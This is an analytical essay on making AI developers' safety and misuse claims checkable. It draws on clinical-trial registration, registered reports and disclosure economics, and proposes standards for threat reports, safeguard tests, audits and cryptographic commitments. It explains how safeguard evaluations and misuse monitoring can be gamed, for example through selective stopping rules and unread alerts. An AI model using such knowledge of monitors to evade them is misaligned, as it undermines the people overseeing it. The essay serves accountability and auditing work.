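The law lets the FDA fine offenders up to $10,000 for each day a violation continues, and inflation adjustments had raised that maximum to $15,107 by 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*. At that rate, a company that ignored the agency for a year would owe about $5.5 million.

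No company has ever had to pay the fine. The FDA starts with a private warning, called a pre-notice. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that the agency had sent 232 of these since 2013. If the warning fails, the agency can issue a formal notice, and a fine may follow if the offender still does nothing for 30 days. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists eight formal notices since 2021, and its column for fines is blank.

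The FDA has become more active in writing to companies and researchers in 2026, but it has refused to start issuing fines. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). When Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned for tougher enforcement, the FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but cited its discretion in refusing to impose penalties, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

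Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, blamed companies for "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". The lawyers Wicks and Clissold thought that might be true in a limited number of cases. In their experience, results usually go unreported because companies miss deadlines, staff leave, or people are confused about whose job it is to report them.

The figures from 2021 fit the lawyers' explanation better. Companies reported 45 percent of their trials on time, compared with 35 percent for universities, hospitals and other sponsors, although companies usually have more to lose from a bad result. The gap between experienced and inexperienced sponsors was wider. Sponsors with 11 or fewer registered trials reported 19 percent on time, while those with nearly a thousand or more reported 66 percent.

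Some researchers seem to hide results on purpose. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites a finding that some had left finished trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely to avoid disclosing results. Disorganisation can also distort the record if academics are more likely to forget about trials that failed.

### Papers accepted before the results exist

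Psychologists have tried a different approach, which removes the reward for a positive result instead of punishing people who hide negative ones. In a *registered report*, researchers send a journal their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes at that stage. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

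Ordinary psychology papers support their hypotheses suspiciously often. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (Ellis, 2022) cites a study in which 91.5 percent of papers in psychology and psychiatry supported the hypothesis they tested, the highest rate of 20 fields. As with the published antidepressant trials, that rate is higher than we should expect even if every hypothesis were true, because researchers commonly plan studies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect.

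*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) directly compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports. 96 percent of the ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of the registered reports.

The format explains only part of this very large gap. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, since a negative result will still get published. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, often ones that people already suspected were wrong, while very few of the ordinary papers did. Leaving out the repeats raises the success rate of registered reports only to about 50 percent, so the repeats can't account for most of the gap. A proper test would assign studies to the two formats at random.

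Ellis considers registered reports the most practical single remedy for unreliable research. They would be hard to require for every drug trial, because companies run trials mainly to win approval, and they don't need a journal's promise to publish for that. Registered reports also do nothing about studies that researchers never submit.

### Which parts did the work

Trial registration has four parts: a public time stamp on each trial's plan, a complete list of trials, someone who compares the plan with the report, and a penalty for departing from the plan. Medicine has mostly built the first two. Anyone who wants to copy the system, including for AI safeguards, needs to know which parts matter.

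The list has probably achieved the most. The FDA could write to the people behind 3,000 overdue trials because their names were on it, whereas before registration outsiders often couldn't tell that a trial was missing. The list also lets people outside government count overdue trials. Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science runs a public tracker, which it set up because the FDA wasn't publicly tracking compliance. The list's main weakness is its scope. ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but the law doesn't require results from most of them, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

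The time stamp is essential for catching switched outcomes, since without one Goldacre and colleagues would often have had nothing to compare the articles with. But the time stamp alone doesn't seem to deter switching much. The trial researchers in their study had mostly declared their outcomes publicly and changed them anyway, presumably because they didn't expect anyone to check.

At one to seven hours per trial, checking all 67 would have taken 67 to 469 hours, which is very little compared with the work of running them. The journals could have done the same checks before publication, when researchers still needed the journals to accept their papers.

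That leverage probably explains why researchers comply with the 2007 law's registration rule far more often than with its reporting rule. By 2021, they had registered 88 percent of covered trials on time but reported results on time for only 39.5 percent of those due. The FDA hadn't fined anyone for breaking either rule. But leading journals turn away unregistered trials, which gives researchers a strong reason to register, and they rarely insist on posted results. In research presented at the Peer Review Congress, none of 18 high-impact journals asked authors to post results in a register. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because registering a trial takes much less work than reporting its results, and the 88 percent leaves out trials that nobody registered.

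Publicity without a penalty seems to do much less. UAEM pressed 39 sponsors with poor records to improve, and their compliance rose by an average of only 2.17 percent between December 2025 and March 2026, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026). UAEM had no comparison group of sponsors it left alone, so the rise may have had other causes.

The FDA's formal notices appear to work far better, although the agency has issued few of them. In an earlier paper, UAEM described them as highly successful in getting sponsors to comply, without the agency collecting any fines.

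## What would a developer have to disclose for its claims to be checkable?

A developer would have to set its rules before it knew the results, publish totals along with its cases, and let someone else choose some of the files and tests to examine. It could do this without publishing anyone's conversations. Once the rules existed, someone would also have to enforce them, as with drug trials.

For one kind of claim, Anthropic already does a good part of this.

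### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Since April 2026 Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, in which selected companies and open-source projects use Mythos to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself and reports flaws to the people who maintain them. Anthropic (2026) publishes totals for each step on a dashboard. By 2 November its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers. As far as it knew, they had patched 629.

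The dashboard also has a ledger, with an entry for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has been using it to check Anthropic's claims. In September he pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. He also found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude had called 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. Nobody could have made that comparison from a list of Anthropic's most impressive finds.

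Some of the criticism goes too far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes in the November ledger with all 37,966 candidates, or 0.6 percent. But Anthropic counts every crash or suspicion Claude produced as a candidate, before anyone has checked it, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. According to the dashboard, maintainers had patched 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, also found that part of VulnCheck's case held up and part relied on an unsupported reading of Anthropic's numbers.

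Anthropic's 94.2 percent figure includes real flaws that someone else had already reported, and it covers only the one-sixth of candidates that outside firms had reviewed. Anthropic sends many other reports to maintainers without outside review. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reviewed 34 reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

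Readers can work out who is right in these disputes because Anthropic published the totals and defined its terms. The introduction to its September threat report has no comparable totals for misuse.

### A standard for threat reports

A checkable threat report would include:

1. a rule for choosing cases, published before the reporting period starts
2. totals at each stage, from the first alert to publication
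3. a definition of disruption, with a count of the people who came back afterwards
4. known failures, such as cases the developer missed or acted on late
5. technical traces, or a statement of who received them and when
6. dated corrections that leave the original figures visible

"Most notable and novel" is too loose a rule for choosing cases, because two honest employees could apply it to the same files and choose differently. A developer could instead promise to publish every operation in which someone broke into a network, stole more than $1 million or seriously hurt anyone, plus 20 chosen at random from the rest. The random cases would show readers what ordinary misuse looks like. If the developer published the rule before the reporting period began, it couldn't write the rule to fit the cases it wanted to feature.

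The table shows what the totals might look like for a fictional developer over six months. **Every number in it is invented.**

| Stage | Invented number | What readers could work out |
|---|---|---|
| Active accounts | 20 million | 60 confirmed operations per million accounts |
| Automated alerts | 50,000 | |
| Alerts that a person read | 8,000 | Nobody read 42,000 alerts |
| Operations confirmed as misuse | 1,200 | 1,165 came from alerts and 35 only from outside tips |
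| Confirmed operations that outsiders reported | 50 | |
| Of those 50, operations the developer had already acted on | 15 | A rough detection rate of 30 percent |
| Operations in which the developer closed every linked account | 1,100 | In 100 operations, at least one account stayed open |
| Of those 1,100, operations whose users came back within 90 days | 220 | At least 20 percent returned |
| Operations that met the rule for serious cases | 40 | |
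| Serious cases published | 34 | The developer withheld six, and must give a reason for each |
| Random cases published from the other 1,160 | 20 | What a typical case looks like |

Even a small number of random cases would be useful. Suppose AI agents ran the attack in 25 of the 34 serious cases but in only one of the 20 random ones. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate (the true share could be anywhere from near zero to about a quarter), but enough to keep readers from concluding that most misuse is autonomous.

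In this table, disruption means that the developer closed every account it had linked to an operation and then watched for 90 days to see whether the same people returned. The report therefore could not come out until at least 90 days after the end of the period it covers. That is too slow for urgent warnings, so the developer should publish those at once and count the cases in the totals later.

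The number of returns is a minimum, because it leaves out people who came back unnoticed. OpenAI would at first have counted the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account as closed with no return. After finding her second account, it would have had to add one return and list the case as a known failure.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) shows how to make such corrections. It explains that three totals went down in November because many reported flaws turned out to be duplicates. It also names the totals, so readers don't have to compare old copies of the page to discover the change.

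Technical traces are harder to disclose, because some reveal how investigators work. When a developer shares traces only in private, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, it could ask one recipient to state publicly whether the traces matched anything in the recipient's logs. It would be useful to readers even if the recipient reported finding no match.

Publishing a total, such as 1,200 confirmed operations, wouldn't help attackers much. Detailed breakdowns could be dangerous, though, because scammers could take advantage of knowing, for example, that nobody reads 99 percent of scam alerts. A developer could instead publish broad categories and give the details to an auditor. It can also describe weaknesses it has fixed much more freely than those it hasn't.

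Privacy matters most for the randomly drawn cases. Many people whom developers ban for violent content are in distress, and a published account of such a case could identify the person even without a name. The developer should leave these cases out of the public report and state how many it left out, though an auditor could still read a few.

Listing known failures would also give plaintiffs more to use. No reporting format can remove that risk, but a legal requirement would spread it more fairly, because it would no longer fall only on companies that chose to admit failures.

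A demanding standard could also lead developers to publish less or investigate less. The law doesn't require most of what threat reports contain, so a company could stop publishing them. It could also reduce its count of confirmed misuse by investigating fewer alerts. The table would then show more unread alerts, which is one reason to include them. Garrity's harshest criticism of Anthropic was possible only because the company had published a ledger. Readers who want more disclosure should judge a company that publishes nothing more harshly than one that publishes unflattering numbers.

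Even good totals from one developer wouldn't support a ranking of companies unless the others counted the same way. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of public reports about failures of AI agents, rules out company rankings and attack success rates because public disclosures don't include how much people used the systems. The first row of the table would help with that, but companies would also need a common definition of an "operation", since one company might count 50 linked accounts as one operation while another counts them as 50.

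### A standard for safeguard claims

The developer chooses the attacks in a safeguard test, so it can also set the rules in advance. Before testing, it would register:

- the harm that the safeguard should prevent
- how it will choose or write the test cases
- the exact model and filters it will test
- how much time, skill and money the simulated attackers will have
- how it will score the answers
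- the result that would count as a pass
- when it will stop testing

It would then report every registered test, including the ones it abandoned.

The stopping rule is the easiest item to forget, and leaving it out can make a poor safeguard look good. Suppose a filter lets 2 percent of attacks through, and the developer will call it a success if it blocks 100 attacks in a row. The chance that the filter passes is:

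0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13

If the developer can repeat the test with new attacks up to ten times and publish the first success, the chance that it gets one is:

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.76

The published result would be true, but if the developer had registered every attempt, readers would also see the failures.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which examines how the software around a model affects its measured safety, describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The study also found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it, which is a good reason to preregister the scoring method too.

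*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that developers make a publicly verifiable plan before anyone builds the test, including the rules for choosing and excluding tasks. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations researchers tried. The same question applies to a developer that tries 30 filter settings and reports the best. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the standard that Reed and colleagues applied, gives developers credit for naming a result that would have changed their conclusion. They get full credit only if they also report whether they registered that result in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

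*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that researchers can register a test for a model before its release. The team tried their method on 14 existing models, registered the full plan on 25 March 2026, and ran it on six models released afterwards. They had also defined in advance which future models would qualify, so they couldn't skip an inconvenient one.

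The date on a publicly registered test plan is weaker evidence that the plan came before the results for an AI test than for a drug trial, unless someone outside the company can inspect the test logs. A developer can test early versions of its own model long before release, and a safeguard test may take only an afternoon, so the developer could run it privately, see the result and then register the plan. That would be much harder with a drug trial, which involves hospitals, patients and an ethics committee for months or years.

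Letting an outsider choose some of the test cases would solve much of this problem. The developer would register its plan before receiving the outsider's cases, and it should report the two sets of results separately. Suppose the filter blocks 99 percent of the developer's own 800 attacks but only 85 percent of an outsider's 200. The combined figure of 96 percent would hide the 14-point gap, which suggests that the developer built its test around attacks it already knew how to stop.

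Developers should also test the model with the safeguard switched off. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that either result alone can mislead. Suppose two models each give useful help with 3 percent of harmful requests when their safeguards are on, but without safeguards one helps with 60 percent and the other with 4 percent. The first developer has evidence of a strong safeguard, while the second mostly has evidence of a weak model, and its safeguard may do little to limit harmful help from a more capable successor. Bowen and colleagues propose giving the detailed results to approved government bodies and setting a minimum for public disclosure.

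*Reproducibility* (2025), which proposes mandatory preregistration for AI research, acknowledges that registering studies can cause stress and lengthen projects, although researchers who have done it generally recommend it. A developer that discovers a new attack should be able to fix its filter immediately. It need only register a test before it claims that the fix works. If the test plan has to change partway through, the developer can report the change, as *Safety Under Scaffolding* did.

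### How to check what must stay secret

Developers often have good reasons to keep test cases, attack methods and users' conversations private. They can still make this private evidence at least partly checkable in four ways.

| Method | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitment | A sealed document hasn't changed since a certain date | That the document is true, or that it's the only one |
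| Confidential deposit | An auditor has held the full file since a certain date | That the developer handed over every file |
| Random sampling | Roughly how common a problem is among the files | Much about rare problems, or about misuse that has no file |
| Delayed publication | Eventually, whatever outsiders can check in the document | Anything before the release date |

A *cryptographic commitment* lets anyone check whether a document has changed between the time a developer commits to it and the time it is published. The developer runs the document through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters, and publishes the string while keeping the document private. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find a second document that gives the same one. When the developer later publishes the document,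 anyone can run it through the same function and see whether the strings match.

If the document is short, the developer should add a long random number to it before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise an outsider could guess the contents by computing the fingerprints of "the test passed" and "the test failed" and seeing which one matched.

Each of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger is the fingerprint of a file describing one flaw, and Anthropic reveals the file once maintainers have had time to fix the flaw. Developers could also publish fingerprints for a set of dangerous test questions, or for each misuse case on the day they close it. If OpenAI had published a fingerprint of its file on the Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025, a court could now check whether anyone had rewritten the file after the killings. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the decision in the file was reasonable.

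A commitment also doesn't stop a developer from sealing two contradictory documents and opening whichever turns out better. A permanent public list of commitments, with a duty to open every entry, would prevent this. Anthropic never removes a fingerprint from its ledger, but if it withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, the public sees only the fingerprint and a date. VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawn entries in November. Anthropic gives some typical reasons for withdrawal, such as a flaw that someone had already reported or an edit that created a new fingerprint, but outsiders can't tell which reason applies to an unrevealed entry.

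The dates are also hard to check. Anthropic takes each "date committed" from its own records and acknowledges that it may have computed or listed the fingerprint later. Outsiders can be sure that a document existed only from the time its fingerprint became public, which may be weeks or months after the stated date because, as Garrity noted, the ledger gets infrequent bulk updates. An independent time stamp on the day of the commitment would easily fix this.

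Commitments would have suited the announcement of 5 December 2026, in which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and they withheld their methods and exact discovery dates. The statement doesn't include a fingerprint of either company's findings. Publishing one would have given nothing away, and the companies could later have used it to prove what they knew that day. (Hash functions are themselves cryptography, and the companies didn't name the affected algorithms. A cautious developer could publish two fingerprints made with unrelated functions.)

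A confidential deposit lets someone outside the company read the document straight away. For example, a developer might give an auditor every case file within a week of closing the case. The auditor could then compare the published account with the original file, and would notice if the developer later produced a more convenient version. But the auditor can't detect a missing file from the deposits alone, so deposits work best with a numbered list of cases.

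Random sampling lets an auditor check a large archive without reading all of it. If 10 percent of a developer's case files contain a serious misstatement, the chance that 30 random files include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96

If only 1 percent of the files have such a problem, the chance falls to 26 percent. A sample of 30 is therefore likely to catch habitual exaggeration but will probably miss a single hidden scandal. The auditor has to pick the files, because 30 files picked by the developer would prove very little.

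The auditor should also sample the alerts that nobody read, of which there were 42,000 in the invented example. If the auditor read 300 of them at random and found real misuse in six, we would expect about 840 missed cases among all the unread alerts, with a plausible range of roughly 300 to 1,800. Readers would learn more about the developer's monitoring from this estimate than from case studies.

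The same method doesn't work well for conversations that never triggered an alert. If one in 100,000 of them involves serious misuse, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. To find some, auditors would have to read the private conversations of a huge number of innocent people. So even a thorough audit would leave the overall detection rate uncertain.

Sampling flagged accounts also intrudes on users' privacy, though less, since the developer's staff may already have read those conversations. To limit the intrusion, the auditor can work on the developer's premises, read files with names removed, and take no copies.

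Delayed publication is the simplest method and depends most on the developer keeping its promise. Anthropic aims to publish details of a software flaw within 90 days, but Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found that in June the company still hadn't revealed ten flaws that were past that deadline. He also found that its policy allowed a 45-day wait after a patch, 14-day extensions and further exceptions in extenuating circumstances. Some of the delays may have protected people who hadn't installed a fix. A developer could keep that flexibility and still be accountable by publishing a list of overdue items with a reason for each.

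### What auditors could find, and what it would cost

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for such outside checks. Independent auditors would use confidential information to verify companies' safety claims. The audits would cover misuse among other risks, and the plan defines four levels of assurance.

At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and largely take the company's word for the rest. At the second, they spend months, interview staff, see records of past incidents and repeat some of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues expect this level to catch cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, but not sophisticated fraud or problems in areas the auditors didn't sample. At the third and fourth levels, auditors would have continuous access and try to detect deliberate deception,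 but Brundage and colleagues don't consider either level feasible yet.

The second level is about right for threat reports. Selective reporting is a bigger worry than invented cases, and an audit at this level should find it. The first level would be too shallow, because an auditor who accepts the company's list of cases can't tell what is missing from it.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford $1 million, but that would be a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning $5 million. Small developers could publish the flow table and skip the audit until they had more users or more capable models. Developers of models that people download and run themselves can't see how people use them, so they can't fill in most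 of the table. They should say so instead of leaving the rows blank.

Several of the plan's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably get more work if companies adopted it. The plan does address the danger that audits turn into box-ticking, and proposes an official body to audit the auditors. It also suggests legal protection for good-faith auditing and safety research. That would reduce the legal risk to auditors, but it wouldn't necessarily protect a developer from being sued over what the auditors found.

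### Two proposals from April 2026

Two papers from April 2026 deal with the AI models that developers use internally, where outsiders again depend on what the company tells them.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to present the strongest arguments against their own safety conclusions. It also asks them to explain any evidence they leave out, since readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the work. It cites METR as a good example, because METR skipped some sabotage tests of GPT-5 and stated that the model's limited abilities made them unnecessary. Developers would use a confidential annex to give regulators details of how they guard against their own staff.

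Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 would have been better if it had included counterarguments. For example, it could have explained that the 80 to 90 percent figure might leave out the work of building the hackers' framework, which would have answered one of the main criticisms before anyone made it. But a company can easily pick a weak argument against itself and rebut it. That would be harder if an outside reviewer wrote the counterarguments and the company replied.

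*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions about models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and recommends starting with four of them. A developer would answer three of these with descriptions, such as what safeguards are in place. The other is what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how. It is the easiest of the four to check because an auditor could count the changes and find that the reported proportion was wrong.

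They propose to address most worries about security and trade secrets by giving the public a summary and trusted outsiders the details. They also report METR's concern that pressure to disclose could discourage companies from examining themselves too closely. Confidential reviews would reduce that pressure, but the public would then have to trust the reviewer.

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders may struggle to verify the reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement stays on record and can be used against them. This is a fair argument about lying, but it is weaker for selective reporting, which leaves no false statement on record. Neither paper recommends that developers let an outsider choose which cases or files to examine.

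### Which measures to adopt first

Nobody has measured how much each of these disclosures reveals relative to its burden on the developer, so the ranking below is a judgement. It applies to a large developer that already keeps reasonable records.

| Rank | Measure | Cost | Main reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Totals at each stage | Low | They put every published case in proportion |
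| 2 | Selection rule set in advance, plus random cases | Low | Readers see ordinary misuse as well as striking cases |
| 3 | Registering and reporting every safeguard test | Low to moderate | Failed tests become visible, if the developer registers honestly |
| 4 | Test cases chosen by an outsider | Moderate | The developer can't build the whole test around known attacks |
| 5 | Random sample of case files and unread alerts | High | An auditor can find out whether the totals are true |
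| 6 | Follow-up on users who return | Moderate | Readers learn whether bans last, but only from the returns that the developer notices |
| 7 | Cryptographic commitments | Very low | They prevent rewriting but reveal nothing until someone opens the document |
| 8 | Public technical traces | Moderate, with some security risk | They help to confirm an attack, but not what the AI did |
| 9 | The developer's own counterarguments | Very low | Their value depends on the developer's candour |

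Random sampling would reveal more than anything else in the table and ranks fifth only because of its price. The largest developers can easily afford $1 million, so for them sampling should probably come right after the totals. It can't come before them because an auditor needs a complete list of files to sample from.

Technical traces rank low here because they help outsiders check a developer's claims less than other disclosures do. They would rank first for a hospital that wants to know whether the same hackers are in its network.

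## How much should a reader discount a claim that cannot be checked?

Few developers yet publish totals or let outsiders pick the test cases, so readers have to judge most claims about misuse and safeguards without checking them. A reader can ask how likely the developer would have been to publish the same report if the claim were false. If it would have been just as likely, the report gives the reader no evidence for the claim, even if every detail in it is accurate.

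### Ten successes and a detection rate

The *likelihood ratio* turns that question into a number. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false

The reader multiplies the odds they gave the claim beforehand by this ratio to get the new odds. Someone who thought a claim was as likely as not (odds of 1 to 1) should move to 4 to 1, or 80 percent, after seeing evidence with a ratio of 4. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

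Suppose people ran 200 harmful operations with a model last year, and its developer publishes ten that it stopped. If the developer catches 90 percent of misuse, it stopped about 180 operations, and if it catches only 10 percent, it stopped about 20. Either way it has enough successes to publish ten, so a reader can't tell from the ten cases which rate is right.

| Detection rate | Operations caught, on average | Chance of catching at least ten | Likelihood ratio for 90% over this rate |
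|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | Nearly 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 100 | Nearly 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 20 | 99.6% | 1.004 |
| 5% | 10 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 2% | 4 | 0.7% | About 130 |

The table is based on the assumption that any developer with ten successes will publish them. If so, the ten cases hardly help us tell a catch rate of 90 percent from one of 10 percent. They are strong evidence against a rate of 2 percent, but only if we know that there were about 200 operations. If there were 10,000, a developer that caught just 1 percent would have about 100 successes to choose from.

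### Eighteen planted cases out of 20

Now suppose that an outsider secretly plants 20 fake operations among the developer's real traffic, and the developer catches 18. If it really catches 90 percent of misuse, the chance of any particular pattern of 18 catches and two misses is 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1². If it catches 50 percent, the chance is 0.5²⁰. So the likelihood ratio is:

(0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²) ÷ 0.5²⁰ ≈ 1,570

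(There are 190 ways to miss two cases out of 20, but that number is the same for both rates, so it cancels out.) A reader who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now be more than 99.9 percent sure that the higher one is correct.

The calculation assumes that the developer has the same chance of catching each planted case, and that catching one doesn't affect its chance of catching the others. It also assumes that the planted cases resemble real misuse, that the developer doesn't know which ones they are, and that the tester reports the results for all 20. If all 20 were romance scams, catching 18 would be good evidence that the developer can catch romance scams, but it would be poor evidence about spies.

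Even a fair test of this size can't reliably distinguish between similar rates. The result favours a rate of 90 percent over 80 percent by only about 2 to 1.

Selective reporting would ruin the test. Suppose the tester planted 40 cases and let the developer choose which 20 to publish. A developer that catches half of all misuse would have a 79 percent chance of catching at least 18 of the 40, enough to publish a score of 18 out of 20 or better. A developer that catches 90 percent would almost certainly catch that many too, so the ratio would fall from 1,570 to about 1.3.

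### When silence is bad news

Developers leave many numbers out of their reports, and economists have worked out how readers should interpret such omissions. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who can withhold information about a product but can't lie about it, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. Milgrom concluded that buyers should assume the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, and that the salesman will therefore leave nothing out. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument that year.

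Suppose three developers catch 90, 50 and 10 percent of misuse. If none of them publishes its rate, readers might assume each catches the average, 50 percent. The best developer would then gain by publishing. Once it has, readers know that the other two average 30 percent, so the middle one also gains by publishing. Readers can then work out that the last developer catches 10 percent, even if it publishes nothing.

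The argument depends on a strong assumption, which Milgrom acknowledged. The buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," and readers of a threat report can't.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even when publishing it wouldn't hurt the business. He answered that investors can't tell whether a quiet manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

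Suppose there are 60 developers, and only 30 have measured their detection rate. Ten of those found a rate of 90 percent, ten found 50 percent and ten found 10 percent. The other 30 have the same mix of rates but don't know it. If the 20 developers with the better results publish them, the silent group consists of the 30 that never measured, which average 50 percent, and the ten that found 10 percent. Together they average 40 percent. A developer that catches 10 percent of misuse can therefore look like one that catches 40 percent if it doesn't publish, and readers cannot infer its true rate from its silence.

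An omission is more suspicious when the developer must have the missing information. A company knows how many accounts it banned, when it opened its investigation and what score a model needed to pass a test. If it leaves those out, plausible reasons include embarrassment, security and oversight. But it may well not know what share of misuse it catches or what happened to the victims, so leaving those out is weaker evidence of bad news.

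### Are readers sceptical enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin tested the theory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a simple game in which one player decides whether to show private information to another. The informed players mostly showed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough when they saw nothing, at least until they had played repeatedly and seen the result of each round. On average, the informed players predicted these reactions accurately, and they withheld more when they expected less suspicion. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers urged policymakers to help customers "understand the sound of silence".

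Threat reports differ from that game because their publishers show some evidence and keep the rest. This is closer to a second situation that Milgrom analysed, where the buyer has time for only a few facts and the salesman picks the most favourable. A sensible buyer then assumes that every fact left out is no better than the worst one shown.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, turned this into an experiment with 414 students. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn at random. The letter A was on 45 percent of the balls in the red urn and 10 percent of those in the yellow one. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one of them, or three in some versions. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses about the colour, while senders earned more the surer the receiver was that the urn was red.

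The same ball is worth very different amounts depending on how many the sender had to choose from. If senders always show an A when they have one, the arithmetic is:

| Balls the sender could choose from | Chance of having an A to show: red urn | Yellow urn | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the urn is red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 99.5% | 1.005 | 50% |

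Receivers who saw an A got it right when the sender had only one ball, with an average guess of 82 percent. When the sender had 50 balls, they lowered their guess to 64 percent. They understood that the sender was choosing, but they didn't allow for it enough. The best guess was about 55 percent, going by Farina and colleagues' regression. (It was above 50 because some senders with a yellow urn declined to show an A, apparently because they didn't want to mislead anyone.)

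These receivers had advantages that readers of threat reports lack. They knew exactly how many balls the sender could choose from, and they learned the urn's colour after each of 30 rounds. The results come from the last 15 rounds. A student game about urns can't show how much a security analyst would over-trust a developer, but if people make this mistake when they know the total, they will probably also make it when they don't.

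When senders had ten or 50 balls, they nearly always showed as many as the rules allowed, so forcing them to show their full quota would have changed very little. A law requiring developers to publish ten cases a year would likewise change very little unless someone else chose some of the cases.

### A guide by type of claim

A single report usually contains several types of claim that deserve different amounts of trust. In the table, "high" means a reader should normally believe the claim unless something contradicts it, "medium" means the reader should consider it noticeably more likely than before, and "low" means the report should barely change how likely the reader thinks it is. These ratings are judgements, and they apply to a large developer with no record of inventing cases.

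| Claim | Default weight | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Something happened | High | Confirmation from a victim or another company; an admission that costs the developer something |
| Who did it | Medium with reasons, low without | Published evidence; a second investigator who started from different evidence |
| How common it is | Low | A known total, or cases chosen at random |
| It is rising | Low | The same detection methods and definitions at both dates; a similar rise in someone else's data |
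| Harm was prevented | Low, even if the ban is certain | Word from the victims; a check on whether users came back; evidence that they needed the model |
| A safeguard works | Low to medium, depending on the test | Attacks chosen by an outsider; a full list of tests; results with the safeguard switched off |

A developer's claim that something happened deserves a high weight because inventing a case is risky and rarely necessary. A developer that has banned thousands of accounts has plenty of real cases to report, and an employee could expose an invented one. That weight applies only to what the developer could see for itself, such as what users typed and which accounts it closed.

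Claims about who was behind the misuse deserve less weight because investigators often work from clues that fit several suspects. A user who speaks Russian could be a spy, a criminal or a student. Anthropic's November 2025 report gave no reasons for blaming the Chinese state, so at the time its "high confidence" deserved little weight.

Claims about trends need particular care because a change in detection can look like a change in the attackers. This may have happened with the 832 accounts that Anthropic analysed in June 2026. A claim that misuse is rising would deserve medium weight if, for example, insurers or police forces saw a similar rise in cases that no AI developer had reported to them.

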